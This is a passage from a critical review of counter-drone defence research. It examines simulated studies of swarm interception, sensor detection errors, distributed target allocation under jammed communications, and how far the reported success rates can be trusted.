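In the last moments, each guard switches to proportional navigation, an established missile-guidance rule. The faster the guard's line of sight to the target rotates, the faster the guard turns.

The protected assets do not appear in either team's costs, so the planner cannot treat an intruder heading for a fuel depot as more urgent than one heading for an empty hangar. This matters less when there are enough guards for every intruder, as there are in every trial here. Each trial has 8 to 12 intruders and 10 to 16 guards, with at least as many guards as intruders.

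Allen compares the game method with two baselines. In the simpler one, each guard pursues the nearest intruder. The "coverage-aware" baseline assigns targets with a formula in which the first guard on an intruder scores 1 point, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01, minus a distance penalty of at most 0.25. Moving a spare guard to an unpursued intruder therefore always raises the score, so every intruder gets at least one guard. The game method uses the same formula for its provisional targets.

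| Guard tactics | All intruders stopped, no evasion | All intruders stopped, evasive intruders | Average share of intruders stopped, evasive intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest intruder | 15.7% | 14.6% | 80.2% |
| Coverage-aware | 95.8% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Differential game | 96.6% | 96.8% | 99.1% |

A defence succeeds only if it stops every intruder, so the simplest baseline can stop four intruders in five and still fail in most attacks. Assigning a guard to each intruder raises the success rate by 80 percentage points, and playing the game raises it by another 2.2 points.

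To find out whether those 2.2 points could be due to chance, Allen ran the coverage-aware and game methods on the same 500 random attacks. Going by the estimated success rates, the game method succeeded in 485 of them and the coverage-aware method in 474. Taken separately, the rates have overlapping margins of uncertainty, 95.1 to 98.2 per cent for the game method and 92.5 to 96.4 per cent for the coverage-aware method. Comparing the results attack by attack is more precise, because both methods face the same unusually hard attacks.

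The paired analysis sorts the attacks into four groups: both methods succeeded, only the game method did, only the coverage-aware method did, or neither did. It starts with a weak prior, worth half an attack in each group, adds the observed counts, and calculates the probability that the game method has the higher true success rate. That probability is 99.9 per cent for evasive intruders and 85.8 per cent for those that do not evade. Only attacks in which one method succeeded and the other failed can favour either method. The 99.9 per cent figure implies that the game method alone succeeded in about a dozen attacks, and the coverage-aware method alone in one or two.

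The game method is very probably better at stopping evasive intruders in this simulation, but the 99.9 per cent figure does not measure how much better. Allen also says the method closes about 41 per cent of the remaining gap to perfect defence. This is correct, since failures fell from 5.4 to 3.2 per cent, but it makes the gain sound much bigger than 11 more attacks stopped out of 500.

It is less clear that the gain comes from game theory. Until the last moments, the coverage-aware guards steer toward the intruder's current position, while the game method plans ahead for a good final approach. Planning ahead might help even if the planner assumed that the intruders would fly straight. Allen did not test a third baseline that plans this way, which would have separated the effect of planning ahead from that of game theory.

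The simulated intruders do not act as players in the game, because they cannot see the guards. The evasive ones make only one to three turns, each lasting three to eight seconds, on a schedule set at launch. Allen acknowledges this and leaves intruders that perceive and react to the guards to future work.

Interception is the most artificial part of the simulation. A guard has to pass within about three metres of an intruder to hit it, but the simulation advances in one-second steps, and at these speeds the two could fly through each other between steps without the program recording a hit. Allen therefore enlarges the interception distance when a guard closes in from behind at low relative speed. With a guard at 75 metres a second directly behind an intruder at 50, the program records an interception at about 76 metres. In a head-on approach at the same speeds, the interception distance is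 only three metres and the gap closes by 125 metres in each step, so the program would miss most collisions.

Every guard in the study is faster than every intruder, partly because guards can stop faster intruders only from the front or the side, where Allen considers the interception model unrealistic. The intruders fly at 45 to 55 metres a second, or about 100 to 123 miles an hour, which is within the range for Shahed-type drones. The simulation ignores altitude. Its central coordinator always has the exact state of every drone and unlimited bandwidth to communicate with every guard.

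The study has no human operator either, and the game method would complicate per-target approval. A guard starts with a provisional target but may intercept a different intruder, so an operator's approval would have to cover the intruder, whichever guard reaches it. If an operator refused an engagement because the drone looked friendly, the software would also have to remove that drone from the list of active intruders. Otherwise the plan could still send a guard towards it, because the guards' cost function covers every drone on the list.

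### Attackers who respond to the defence

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker a more active role by using a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. The defender has to be unpredictable. If one defence drone always guards the first of two equally valuable buildings, the attacker strikes the second and succeeds every time. If the drone chooses a building at random, the attacker succeeds half the time.

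A real city has far too many locations to work this out directly, with between about 2,200 and 277,000 on the maps in the study. The method groups locations into neighbourhoods, solves a game with one attacker and one defender in each, and uses the results to distribute the defence drones. In tests on maps of 80 cities, it protected cities better than greedy rules based on earlier work. Mutzari and colleagues also changed the values of the targets slightly and found that the results changed in proportion, so the method is not very sensitive to small errors in those values.

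Their defender knows less than Allen's. It does not know where an attacking drone is until that drone's first strike, but can follow it perfectly from then on. The attacker never sees the defence drones, but it knows how they choose their positions and plans its routes accordingly. An attacking drone is always destroyed when it is at the same location as a defence drone. Every attack is hostile here too, so the study does not test identification.

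The attackers can be trained as well. Honhaga, Do and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, describe a simulator from the University of Adelaide and Australia's defence science agency in which either side, or both, can learn by reinforcement learning. They argue that attackers who learn can expose weaknesses that predictable ones would not. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies competitive training to interceptors that carry nets. Palmas has released his code and trained policy, so someone could train attackers against that policy and see how much of its advantage remains.

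### How to read a gain over a baseline

A gain over a baseline shows that one method did better than another on a particular set of attacks in a particular simulator. The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. If Allen had compared the game method only with guards that pursue the nearest intruder, the improvement would have been 82 percentage points instead of 2.2. Kim, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *A Surveillance Evasion Game with Continuous Sensor Redeployment via Bilevel Optimization*, report that their method for positioning sensors made detection four times as likely as random placement did. They used random placement as the baseline because they knew of no directly comparable earlier method. That is a fair reason, but a security officer choosing positions from a map would probably also do better than random placement.

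The difference between two methods' success rates can be more reliable than either rate. If a simulator makes every hit a little too easy, both rates will be too high, but the better method may well still be better. The comparison can be misleading, however, when an assumption favours one of the methods. Allen's interception rule favours approaches from behind, so a tactic that produces more of them has an advantage in the simulation that it might not have with real drones.

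Simplified physics can also change what a policy learns. *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) compares two ways of training a policy to steer an interceptor. Training with a quadcopter's flight dynamics gave interception rates at least 30 per cent higher on average than training with a model that treats the aircraft as a moving point. This comparison was also simulated, with an intruder that flew at constant speed and never left the interceptor's view.

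The 96.8 per cent figure is therefore the success rate when the sensors detect every intruder, the links never fail, the intruders do not react and the interception rule is right. It does not estimate how often such a defence would work in the field. Relaxing one of these assumptions can lower the success rate by more than the better method raises it. If the sensors missed one intruder in a hundred, independently of the others, they would miss at least one in nearly 10 per cent of ten-drone attacks. Estimating reliability in the field would require using the simulator to predict the results of live trials in advance and then comparing the predictions with the outcomes, which neither Palmas nor Allen did.

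Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to steer a fixed-wing interceptor and report that it intercepted targets both in simulation and in real flights. Their claim that the policy outperforms classical controllers "under most conditions" applies only to the simulation.

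## Simulations with missed and uncertain detections

Sensor errors can weaken a defence in four ways. The sensors may miss a drone, so no effector engages it. They may detect it but get its position wrong, which lowers the chance of a hit and can hide which drone will arrive first. The system may misclassify a drone, for example by labelling one with a large warhead as a camera drone, or choosing a jammer against one that has no radio link. Or it may mistake something harmless, such as a bird, a police drone or an airliner, for an attacker.

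In Manne's formula, a missed drone is left out of the sum, a position error makes the hit probabilities wrong, and misclassifying a drone gives it the wrong value. A harmless object mistaken for an attacker adds a term that should not be there. The first three errors mainly endanger whatever the system protects, but the last can kill people who have nothing to do with the attack.

Palmas simulates noisy positions and misclassified drones, but his sensors never lose a drone. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026), a study from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, adds missed detections.

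| Simulation | Drone not detected | Position imprecise | Drone misclassified | Harmless object taken for a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmas | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allen | No | No | No | No |
| Mutzari and colleagues | Yes, until its first strike | No | No | No |
| Pandey and Muniraj | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### From a sensor reading to an interceptor

In the simulation, ten attackers head for a cylindrical protected zone and six interceptor drones try to stop them. The zone has a radius of 10 abstract units, and an interceptor stops an attacker by coming within 1.5 units of it. At regular intervals, which the study calls windows, the software updates its list of detected drones and decides again which interceptor should chase which attacker.

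It first calculates the probability of detecting each attacker:

$$P_d = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right)\, Q\left(\frac{\Gamma-\mathrm{SNR}}{\sigma_n}\right)$$

$d$ is the distance from the sensor to the attacker's measured position, and $\sigma_r$ sets how quickly detection fades with distance. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far the drone's signal stands out from the background. $Q$ is the chance that a random number from a standard bell curve exceeds the value in brackets. This chance is one half when the SNR equals $\Gamma$, and $\sigma_n$ sets how sharply it changes around that point.

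Pandey and Muniraj set $\Gamma$ to 8, $\sigma_n$ to 5 and the base value of $\sigma_r$ to 10. If $\sigma_r$ stays at 10, a drone 15 units away has a detection probability of about 0.16 at an SNR of 8 and about 0.05 at an SNR of 3.

The software then compares this probability with a threshold, which is 0.10 in the main experiment, so it lists the drone at 0.16 but not the one at 0.05. This step isn't random, so the software always counts a drone at 0.11 as detected and never counts one at 0.09. The randomness comes earlier, from noise in the measurements. With a real sensor, a lower threshold would pick up more drones but also more birds. In the simulation, it causes no false alarms because the simulation contains only attackers.

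Next, the software draws a graph of the swarm, in which each detected drone is a point and lines join drones that may be working together. Each drone's position is uncertain, so the software represents it as a cloud of possible positions. It joins two drones if their clouds overlap enough, compared with the pair that overlaps most. The graph is used to find drones that are important to the swarm, such as those that connect two groups. But overlapping clouds are weak evidence that two drones are communicating, because worse sensors produce larger clouds and so can make drones appear more connected.

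The software then gives each detected drone $i$ a criticality score:

$$C_i = s_i\,(w_1 R_i + w_2 N_i + w_3 D_i + w_4 M_i)$$

$R_i$ rises as the drone's time to reach the zone shrinks, $N_i$ measures the drone's importance in the graph, and $D_i$ measures how close it is to the zone. To compute $M_i$, the software samples places where the drone may be in the next window and counts how many lie inside the zone. It uses those counts to estimate the risk of a breach several windows ahead. The designer chooses the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$.

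The factor $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is lower when the position estimate is less reliable, so a drone whose position is uncertain ranks below an equally urgent one that the sensors can locate well. This may be a sensible use of scarce interceptors, but it also benefits an attacker whose drones are hard to locate.

The assignment step pairs each interceptor with at most one attacker and each attacker with at most one interceptor. It favours short interception times and high criticality scores, and heavily penalises pairings in which the interceptor would arrive too late. Including possible collisions between interceptors makes the full problem slow to solve, so the software uses the Hungarian method, a standard exact algorithm for one-to-one pairing, and leaves collision avoidance to the flight controls.

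An interceptor may switch targets only if switching brings more than a set improvement, and it must then wait before switching again. Without these limits, a drone that was detected only intermittently could make interceptors turn back and forth without reaching any target.

### What imperfect sensing costs

In simulations of 5,000 attacks each, the interceptors stopped 99.9 per cent of attackers with perfect sensing and 85.6 per cent with probabilistic sensing. In the second case, the other 14.4 per cent reached the zone. The method for building the swarm graph also differed between the two experiments, but a separate test suggests that this matters little, so the difference in sensing probably explains nearly all of the gap.

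The second figure means that an average of 1.44 of the ten attackers get through. If each attacker's chance were independent of the others, the defence would stop all ten in about 21 per cent of attacks, compared with 99 per cent under perfect sensing. Pandey and Muniraj measured how often this happened in smaller experiments, with 100 attacks per setting. The full method prevented every breach in 10 to 37 per cent of attacks, depending on the settings.

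They also ran an ablation study, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time to find out what it contributes. The table gives the percentage of attacks without a breach.

| Version | Normal settings | Detection threshold raised to 0.35 | Slower interceptors, smaller capture radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 23 | 27 | 17 |
| Without importance in the graph | 26 | 29 | 18 |
| Without breach-risk prediction | 23 | 29 | 17 |
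| Without the switching step | 22 | 27 | 17 |
| Time as the only criterion | 26 | 27 | 16 |
| Greedy assignment | 7 | 11 | 9 |

Only greedy assignment makes a clear difference, much as in the earlier laser-and-gun example. The 95 per cent margins are mostly about eight percentage points either way, so the study could easily miss a small benefit from the other parts. But the time-only version did about as well as the full method under normal settings and ran in 0.23 seconds instead of 2.6.

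These results give little support to Pandey and Muniraj's argument that prediction and switching become more valuable when the sensors provide frequent, informative detections. The graph also could not have helped much, because it contained fewer than one line on average under normal settings and almost none at thresholds of 0.25 and above.

The sensitivity study keeps the whole method and varies its settings. Raising the detection threshold improved the defence, even though the software then lists fewer attackers. Averaged over four interceptor speeds, the share of attacks without a breach rose from 18 per cent at a threshold of 0.05 to 27 per cent at 0.35, and the average number of breaches fell from 1.58 to 1.25. A second set of runs, which varied how readily the software joined drones in the graph, showed a similar pattern. Faster interceptors did not reliably improve the defence. At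 a threshold of 0.40, the share of attacks without a breach fell from 28 to 17 per cent when interceptor speed rose from 3.0 to 4.5 units per step, although chance could account for much of that drop.

Pandey and Muniraj call the 0.35 setting "DegradedSensing" and treat a shortage of detections as its main limitation, but they do not explain why the defence did no worse. A shorter list of detected drones may concentrate the interceptors on the nearest ones, or the program may let interceptors keep chasing drones that have dropped off the list. Until the cause is known, this simulation is a poor guide to how sensitive a real detector should be.

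The study also includes tests of attackers that weave, circle towards the zone or move at random. It describes only one such attack, in which the interceptors stopped all ten attackers, and gives no success rate over many attacks.

### What the finite-time guarantees cover

Pandey and Muniraj also prove that the defence will make its first capture within a finite expected time after the first detection, and will eventually stop every attacker. The proofs make several assumptions:

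- Interceptors fly faster than attackers.
- A ground sensor stands inside the protected zone or on its edge.
- A central node receives the detections and directs all the interceptors.
- The links between them are secure and reliable.
- The sensor eventually detects at least one attacker.
- From then on, in every window, a minimum share of the possible engagements goes ahead, each with a minimum chance of success.

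The last assumption does most of the work. If every window brings at least a 0.2 chance of a capture, the chance of ten windows passing without one is at most $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. For $A$ attackers and $D$ interceptors, with at least as many attackers as interceptors, the expected number of windows needed to stop them all after the first detection is at most

$$\frac{A-D}{\Theta D} + \frac{1+\ln D}{\Theta}$$

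where $\Theta$ is the minimum share of engagements multiplied by their minimum chance of success. The first part covers the period when attackers outnumber interceptors, and the second covers the rest.

The study estimates $\Theta$ from the simulations as 0.155 under normal settings, which gives about 22 windows. With the threshold at 0.35, the estimate falls to 0.001, which gives about 3,500 windows. The guarantee still holds mathematically, but it is useless to a defender because the simulated attacks last only 150 to 200 steps.

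The proof also counts an attacker as gone only when an interceptor has stopped it, and its equations do not model attackers reaching the protected zone. The defence can therefore satisfy the theoretical guarantee even though 14.4 per cent of attackers get through in the simulation.

In the main experiment, interceptors can fly 3.5 times as fast as the fastest attacker, a much larger advantage than Allen's guards have at 75 metres a second against intruders at about 50. If Pandey and Muniraj's fastest attacker also flew at 50 metres a second and each step lasted one second, their interceptors would reach 175 metres a second and stop an attacker from 75 metres away.

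The model does not include false alarms or friendly aircraft. It has a probability of missing a drone, but it defines the detected list as a subset of the active attackers, so nothing else can appear on the list. In a real defence, two birds on the list could occupy two of the six interceptors. A friendly aircraft on the list would get a criticality score and an interceptor like any other target.

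### What memory could add

The assignment formula covers only drones on the current list. The software projects the positions of drones it has temporarily lost, but does not assign an interceptor to one until that drone is back on the list.

A belief state, the running set of probabilities, would use the whole history of observations. Suppose a sensor has a 0.3 chance of registering a drone on each look, and a 0.05 chance of registering something when no drone is there. A threshold of 0.35 would exclude the drone every time, but over five independent looks the sensor has an 83 per cent chance of registering it at least once. If the defender starts with a 10 per cent belief that a drone is there, two registrations in five looks raise that to about 62 per cent, and one raises it to about 16 per cent. Repeated looks help less if they share a cause of error, such as a hill in the way.

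Recurrent policies offer an approximation that takes less computation. They keep a set of internal numbers and update it with each observation. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), a study of software that probes computer networks for weaknesses, uses a common type called long short-term memory (LSTM). The LSTM compresses past observations into a record that the policy can use to approximate the true state.

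*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) compares policies with and without memory for a simulated drone flying among intruders. The policy without memory levelled off at about 10 per cent success with three intruders. The policy with memory exceeded 75 per cent success at every stage of training and advanced to the final setting with ten intruders. The researchers could also recover the distance to the nearest intruder from that policy's internal state, which retained some information no longer in the current observation.

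That drone only had to find its own way, so the result doesn't show how much memory would help to allocate effectors against a swarm. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured this. Palmas's policy already has a very short memory, because it receives recent positions as well as current ones. Someone could test whether more memory helps by randomly removing drones from his sensor picture and comparing his policy with a recurrent one.

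Memory could preserve a wrong label after the evidence for it had gone, and an operator cannot read an LSTM's internal numbers as probabilities. Training only on hostile drones also does not reward a policy for remembering evidence that a drone is friendly.

### What independent trials have measured

Whether 85.6 per cent is too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on how well real sensors perform against small drones. Janes (2023) quotes Geert De Cubber, who coordinated the European test project COURAGEOUS, as saying that several companies claim to detect 90 or 95 per cent of drones, but that without a standard test "these performance claims are worthless". Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues (2024), in *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions*, also conclude that such claims lack evidence. DTI stands for detection, tracking and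 identification.

Even if a sensor's detection rate is accurate, a buyer also needs to know how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a sensor detects 95 per cent of drones and mistakes 1 per cent of birds for drones. At a site where 1,000 birds and one drone pass each day, a person checking its alerts would find about ten birds for every drone.

INTERPOL (2022) and the Norwegian police ran one of the more open independent trials at Oslo's Gardermoen airport in September 2021. They tested 17 counter-drone systems over three days while the airport stayed in operation. They recorded what each operator's screen displayed, compared it with the drone's flight log and counted false positives.

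INTERPOL's summary gives points instead of detection rates. A system earned 50 points for detecting the drone, another 50 for locating it to within 100 metres, and smaller amounts for details such as speed and height. It lost three points for each false alarm, so 16 false alarms lowered its score by less than failing to detect the drone. The seven systems in the test of passive sensors, which emit no signals, averaged between 146 and 388 points. Those scores indicate that the systems differed widely, but an engineer cannot turn them into the detection probabilities that a simulation needs.

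The conditions were also fairly favourable, because the drones were unmodified commercial models and the manufacturers' trained staff operated the systems. INTERPOL acknowledges that the results might have differed with custom-built or modified drones. However, suppliers had only nine hours to set up, and many needed longer.

COURAGEOUS has since developed a method that would produce more useful figures. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) describes trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain, in which onboard GPS loggers recorded the drones' true paths. The method measures errors by how long they last. If a drone flies for 100 seconds and the system tracks and identifies it for 80, the method counts 80 seconds of true positives and 20 of false negatives. If the system also tracks a bird as a drone for 40 seconds, two-thirds of its reported drone time is correct.

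The trials therefore measured both misses and false alarms, but the data are not public. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* states that performance data for tools protecting critical infrastructure are security-sensitive and "cannot be shared". INTERPOL promises on its *Project Courageous* page to share the test results with relevant authorities, but researchers outside those authorities cannot use them to check a simulation.

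Unmanned Airspace's *US DHS reports positive results of trials using radar* describes tests by the US Department of Homeland Security on a harder case, "dark" swarms that emit little or no radio signal or noise. The department reported some positive results, which is encouraging, but the high-level information it published is not enough to set a detection probability.

The European trials therefore provide no public rates to compare with the simulated ones. Palmas's assumption that sensors get a drone's size right 80 per cent of the time may be roughly correct or badly wrong. Pandey and Muniraj's detection curve would be difficult to check even with published data, because it uses abstract units of distance and someone would first have to decide how many metres a unit represents.

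### The operator gets the same picture

Pandey and Muniraj's simulation has no human operator. If an engineer added a screen to such a system, the obvious choice would be to list the detected drones with their criticality scores. An attacking drone just below the detection threshold would then be missing from both the screen and the allocation. Neither per-target approval nor supervision with veto would help against that drone, because there would be no planned engagement for the operator to approve or stop.

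A harmless object on the list causes a different problem, because it looks like every other target. The criticality score measures how soon an object may reach the protected zone and is calculated on the assumption that the object is hostile. A medical helicopter approaching an airbase could therefore score very high. An operator who read the score as a measure of hostile intent would have more reason to approve the shot as the helicopter came closer.

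How much a human operator adds depends largely on whether they have information that the software lacks. Suppose five of every 100 tracks labelled hostile are harmless. An operator who recognises four of the five on a separate camera feed reduces the wrongful engagements to one. An operator who has only the merged track may approve all five, just as air-defence crews have sometimes approved engagements of harmless aircraft that their systems had labelled hostile. Giving that operator more time would not help much.

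Designers could display weak contacts as faint symbols, draw the uncertainty around each position and mark which sensor last registered the object, though the display would take longer to read. Limiting how often the recommended pairings change might also help the operator, because pairings that changed in every window could be out of date before the operator had finished checking them.

Organisers of an exercise that tests operators with deliberately wrong recommendations could record the screens and compare them with the true flight paths, as INTERPOL does. They could then tell which mistakes operators made despite having the right information and which they made because the screen lacked it.

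## Communication loss and physical disturbance in simulations and flight tests

Allen's guards and Pandey and Muniraj's interceptors get their targets from a central computer over links that never fail. A central computer keeps one list of which interceptor is chasing which drone, so it won't send two after the same drone by accident. But it gives an attacker one computer to destroy and one set of links to jam. Alternatively, each defender can choose its own targets from what its sensors detect and what the other defenders report. The defence can then survive the loss of any one defender, but the defenders may have conflicting information about which of them is chasing which drone.

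### One outdated message

Suppose, with invented figures, that two interceptors face drones A and B, which threaten losses of 10 and 9. Each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of hitting. Interceptor 1 reports that it is going for B. A few seconds later the drones turn and A comes closer, so interceptor 1 switches to A and sends a second message, which jamming blocks. Interceptor 2 has received only the first message, so it treats B as covered and also goes for A, which leaves no interceptor going for B.

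The expected loss is now 9.9, compared with 5.7 if the interceptors had split up. Both followed a sensible rule, and neither has any sign that something is wrong. An operator whose screen shows interceptor 2's information would see one interceptor targeting each drone and have no reason to step in.

Defenders could avoid this without messages by dividing the sky into sectors beforehand. But if most attackers came through one sector, its defenders would run out of shots while their neighbours had nothing to do. Most distributed methods therefore let the defenders negotiate.

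### How launchers agree on targets

Distributed Marginal Return, the method that Mammadov and colleagues developed for launchers with no central command node, is a kind of auction:

1. Each launcher calculates how much each of its weapons would reduce the expected loss if it fired at each target, minus the cost of using the weapon. It lists the positive results as bids.
2. The launchers send each other their lists and relay them to any launcher out of direct range.
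3. Every launcher merges the lists and accepts the highest bid. It deletes all other bids that involve the same weapon or the same target, then accepts the highest bid left, and so on until the list is empty.
4. In the next round, the launchers bid again on changes to the plan, such as moving a weapon to another target.

In the earlier example, two interceptors each have a 0.7 chance of hitting, and drones A and B threaten losses of 10 and 4. If each interceptor is on its own launcher and costs nothing to use, both launchers bid 7 for A and 2.8 for B. If ties go to launcher 1, both launchers accept launcher 1's bid for A and delete its bid for B, along with launcher 2's bid for A. They then accept launcher 2's bid for B. After one exchange of lists, they have the best plan, with an expected loss of 4.2.

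Launcher 2's bid for A must be discarded because it was calculated as if nobody else were firing at A, so it now overstates the gain. Bids for different targets with different weapons do not affect each other in this way. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the reductions from such bids add up exactly (here to 9.8), so the launchers can accept many bids in one round.

The method stops when no launcher can improve the plan by moving a single weapon, so it may miss the best plan. In the earlier laser-and-gun example, it would stop at the same poor assignment as the greedy rule, because moving either weapon alone makes the result worse and the better plan requires switching both at once.

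Mammadov and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 100 random problems with up to 30 targets, 15 launchers and 10 weapons per launcher. They compared it with the Consensus-Based Auction Algorithm, which allows only one weapon per target, and with GRAPE, which accepts changes from only one launcher per round. In most cases, the new method did as well after one round of messages as the other two did after three to six. On 100 much smaller problems, where a computer could check every assignment, its median result almost matched the optimum after one or two rounds.

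GRAPE is the fairer of the two baselines because the other can assign only one weapon to each target. An average problem in the main test had about 44 weapons and 15 or 16 targets, so the other baseline had to leave most of the weapons unused. Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge this handicap.

The amount of communication in a round also varies. With 15 launchers, each of the 15 lists has to reach 14 receivers, and a launcher with ten weapons and 30 targets may have up to 300 bids on its list. Relaying adds more transmissions. The number of transmissions matters to a launcher under attack because each one can reveal its position, as Mammadov and colleagues point out.

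A lost link is a bigger problem, because in the published procedure each launcher waits until it has every other launcher's list before it accepts any bid. If jamming cuts off one launcher, the rest wait for it indefinitely. An engineer could add a time limit, but then two launchers might merge different lists and arrive at different plans, which is how drone B got through in the example with the outdated message. Mammadov and colleagues say they designed their method for intermittent networks, but their simulations did not drop any messages or cut any links.

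### When the network is in pieces

*CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a network that is disconnected nearly all the time. It concerns general task allocation, not weapons. Simulated drones deliver medicine and food to people stranded by a disaster, and each delivery has a deadline. The area is 10 kilometres square, but the drones' radios reach only 250 metres. With ten drones, the largest group in contact contained 15 per cent of the swarm on average, so a typical drone was alone. A whole mission included about 15 encounters between pairs of drones, with a median length of 12 seconds.

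Under CC-OPI, the drones never stop to wait for agreement. Each follows its own plan and revises it when another drone comes into or goes out of range, when it finishes a delivery, or when a check every 20 seconds finds a deadline approaching. To keep drones from chasing the same distant task, the method multiplies the cost of each task by

$$\mu = 1 + \lambda \bar{d}^{\,\gamma}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the distance from the drone's starting point to the task, as a fraction of the map's diagonal, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the penalty. Each drone therefore tends to stay in its own area even when it has no contact with the others. The penalty disappears for a task that is close to its deadline and has no drone assigned to it. A drone that is within 50 metres of its next task, or already working on it, locks that task so that no other drone can take it over. When drones meet,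 they also exchange lists of completed tasks.

Liu and Zhang compared CC-OPI with two established methods, Performance Impact (PI) and the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA), and with fixed territories. The table gives the averages over 30 random missions with ten drones and 30 deliveries.

| Method | Radio range | Reachable tasks completed | Broadcasts per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
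| PI, planned once | Unlimited | 83.9% | 5.1 |
| CBBA, planned once | Unlimited | 82.1% | 4.2 |
| PI, planned once | 250 m | 59.8% | 4.4 |
| CBBA, planned once | 250 m | 59.2% | 3.7 |
| Fixed territories | 250 m | 72.1% | 49.2 |
| PI, replanned in flight | 250 m | 73.0% | 72.1 |
| CBBA, replanned in flight | 250 m | 70.8% | 123.3 |
| CC-OPI | 250 m | 78.9% | 54.7 |

When communication range is limited to 250 metres, planning only once works badly because most drones start with no others in range and must plan alone. Replanning in flight improves PI by 13 percentage points, and CC-OPI's extra rules add another six. Fixed territories do about as well as PI with replanning, so a designer can get much of the benefit by dividing up the map in advance. Relying heavily on full communication is risky. A variant of PI that tries to assign as many tasks as possible did best with unlimited range, at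 90.4 per cent, but worst at 250 metres, at 25.1 per cent.

CC-OPI needs about 11 times as many broadcasts per completed task as PI with unlimited range. Most CC-OPI broadcasts reach nobody, and the average number of receivers is 0.25. Unreceived broadcasts do little harm to a rescue team, but a launcher or interceptor that broadcasts can reveal its position to the enemy even when no friendly unit receives the message.

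Replanning can also make assignments unstable. Under CBBA with replanning, tasks changed hands a median of 660 times per mission, or about once every two seconds, compared with 19 times under CC-OPI. Liu and Zhang caution that the two counts are not directly comparable, because CBBA releases several tasks whenever it loses one. Still, an operator who had to approve each pairing could not keep up with changes at or near that rate.

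Two drones that are out of contact can still choose the same task under CC-OPI. In a rescue mission, the second drone to arrive finds the task done and flies on. The detour wastes distance (about 45 of the swarm's 105 kilometres in the missions in the table), but the drone can still make its next delivery. An interceptor with a few minutes of battery may not be able to reach another target. The delivery locations are also fixed and known to every drone from the start, whereas attacking drones move and may not have been detected yet. CC-OPI's 78.9 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how many attackers a defence with broken links would stop.

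### Defenders that exchange no messages at all

Defenders can also coordinate by watching each other. Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026) tried this indoors with real robots in *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*. Without using GPS or exchanging messages, three palm-sized quadcopters defended a small ground vehicle against a fourth.

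The defenders circle the vehicle and keep evenly spaced. Each one adjusts how fast it circles according to the gaps to its neighbours:

$$\omega = \omega_0 + k\left(\frac{1}{g_{\text{behind}}} - \frac{1}{g_{\text{ahead}}}\right)$$

Here $\omega_0$ is the normal turning speed, $k$ sets the strength of the correction, and $g_{\text{ahead}}$ and $g_{\text{behind}}$ are the angles to the next defender in each direction. A defender slows down when it gets too close to the one ahead and speeds up when another is close behind. Each defender needs to observe only two neighbours, so the same rule works for larger swarms and after losses.

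When the attacker came within 3.5 metres of the vehicle, the defenders flew over and circled the attacker instead. When it came within one metre, they tightened the circle to hit it. To avoid damage, the software stopped them when the circle's radius reached two centimetres. The defenders were meant to stay 120 degrees apart. While they circled the vehicle, the gaps ranged from 60 to 180 degrees, but the defenders stayed at least half a metre from each other.

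Silveria and colleagues call the trial a success, but they give no number of attempts and no success rate. The quadcopters were too small to carry suitable sensors, so a motion-capture system in the room measured positions, and the software added random errors to them. Each defender had an unlimited field of view that nothing could block. The trial therefore tested coordination without messages, but not whether drones could observe each other well enough outdoors to coordinate this way.

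The defenders also did not have to divide targets among themselves, because there was only one attacker. All three left the vehicle to surround it, so a second attacker would have found the vehicle unguarded. Silveria and colleagues leave attacks by several drones to future work.

### Wind, delay and the chance of a miss

In Manne's formula, everything that can go wrong between launch and impact goes into a single hit probability, such as 0.7. A flight simulator instead calculates the interceptor's path, and a miss happens when the path doesn't come close enough to the target. The simulator that van Hamersveld and colleagues built for their fixed-wing interceptor includes several physical disturbances. In the hardest stage that their policy reached in training, these were:

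- steady wind of up to 4.5 metres a second, plus random gusts
- a delay of 0.06 seconds between the camera image and the detection
- control surfaces and a throttle that respond gradually to commands
- random changes of up to 25 per cent in the aircraft's properties, because the model of the aircraft is never exactly right.

The simulator represents the gradual response with the equation

$$\dot{\delta} = \frac{\delta_{\text{cmd}} - \delta}{\tau}$$

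where $\delta$ is the actual setting and $\delta_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded one. The setting covers about 63 per cent of the remaining difference in each period $\tau$, which is 0.05 seconds for the control surfaces and 0.4 seconds for the throttle.

Even short delays matter. If the interceptor is turning at 60 degrees a second, a 0.06-second delay makes the target appear 3.6 degrees off its true direction. At a range of 50 metres, that is an error of about three metres, and the interceptor has to get within three metres of its target.

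In simulation, even a wind of 9 metres a second hardly affected the policy. The direction of approach made far more difference. The policy had trained mainly on chases from behind, and it intercepted 83.3 per cent of targets that way, 57.6 per cent head-on and 47.2 per cent at an angle of 45 degrees. An allocator that used one average hit probability for this interceptor would overestimate its chances against drones flying towards it and underestimate them against drones flying away.

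### What happened in flight

Van Hamersveld and colleagues then flew the policy on a model aircraft with a 1.7-metre wingspan at Valkenburg airfield in the Netherlands. At first they could not tell whether a failure came from the steering or the camera, so they began with virtual targets, which software inserted into the camera data at known coordinates. They later used a second aircraft as the target, and its pilot tried to evade.

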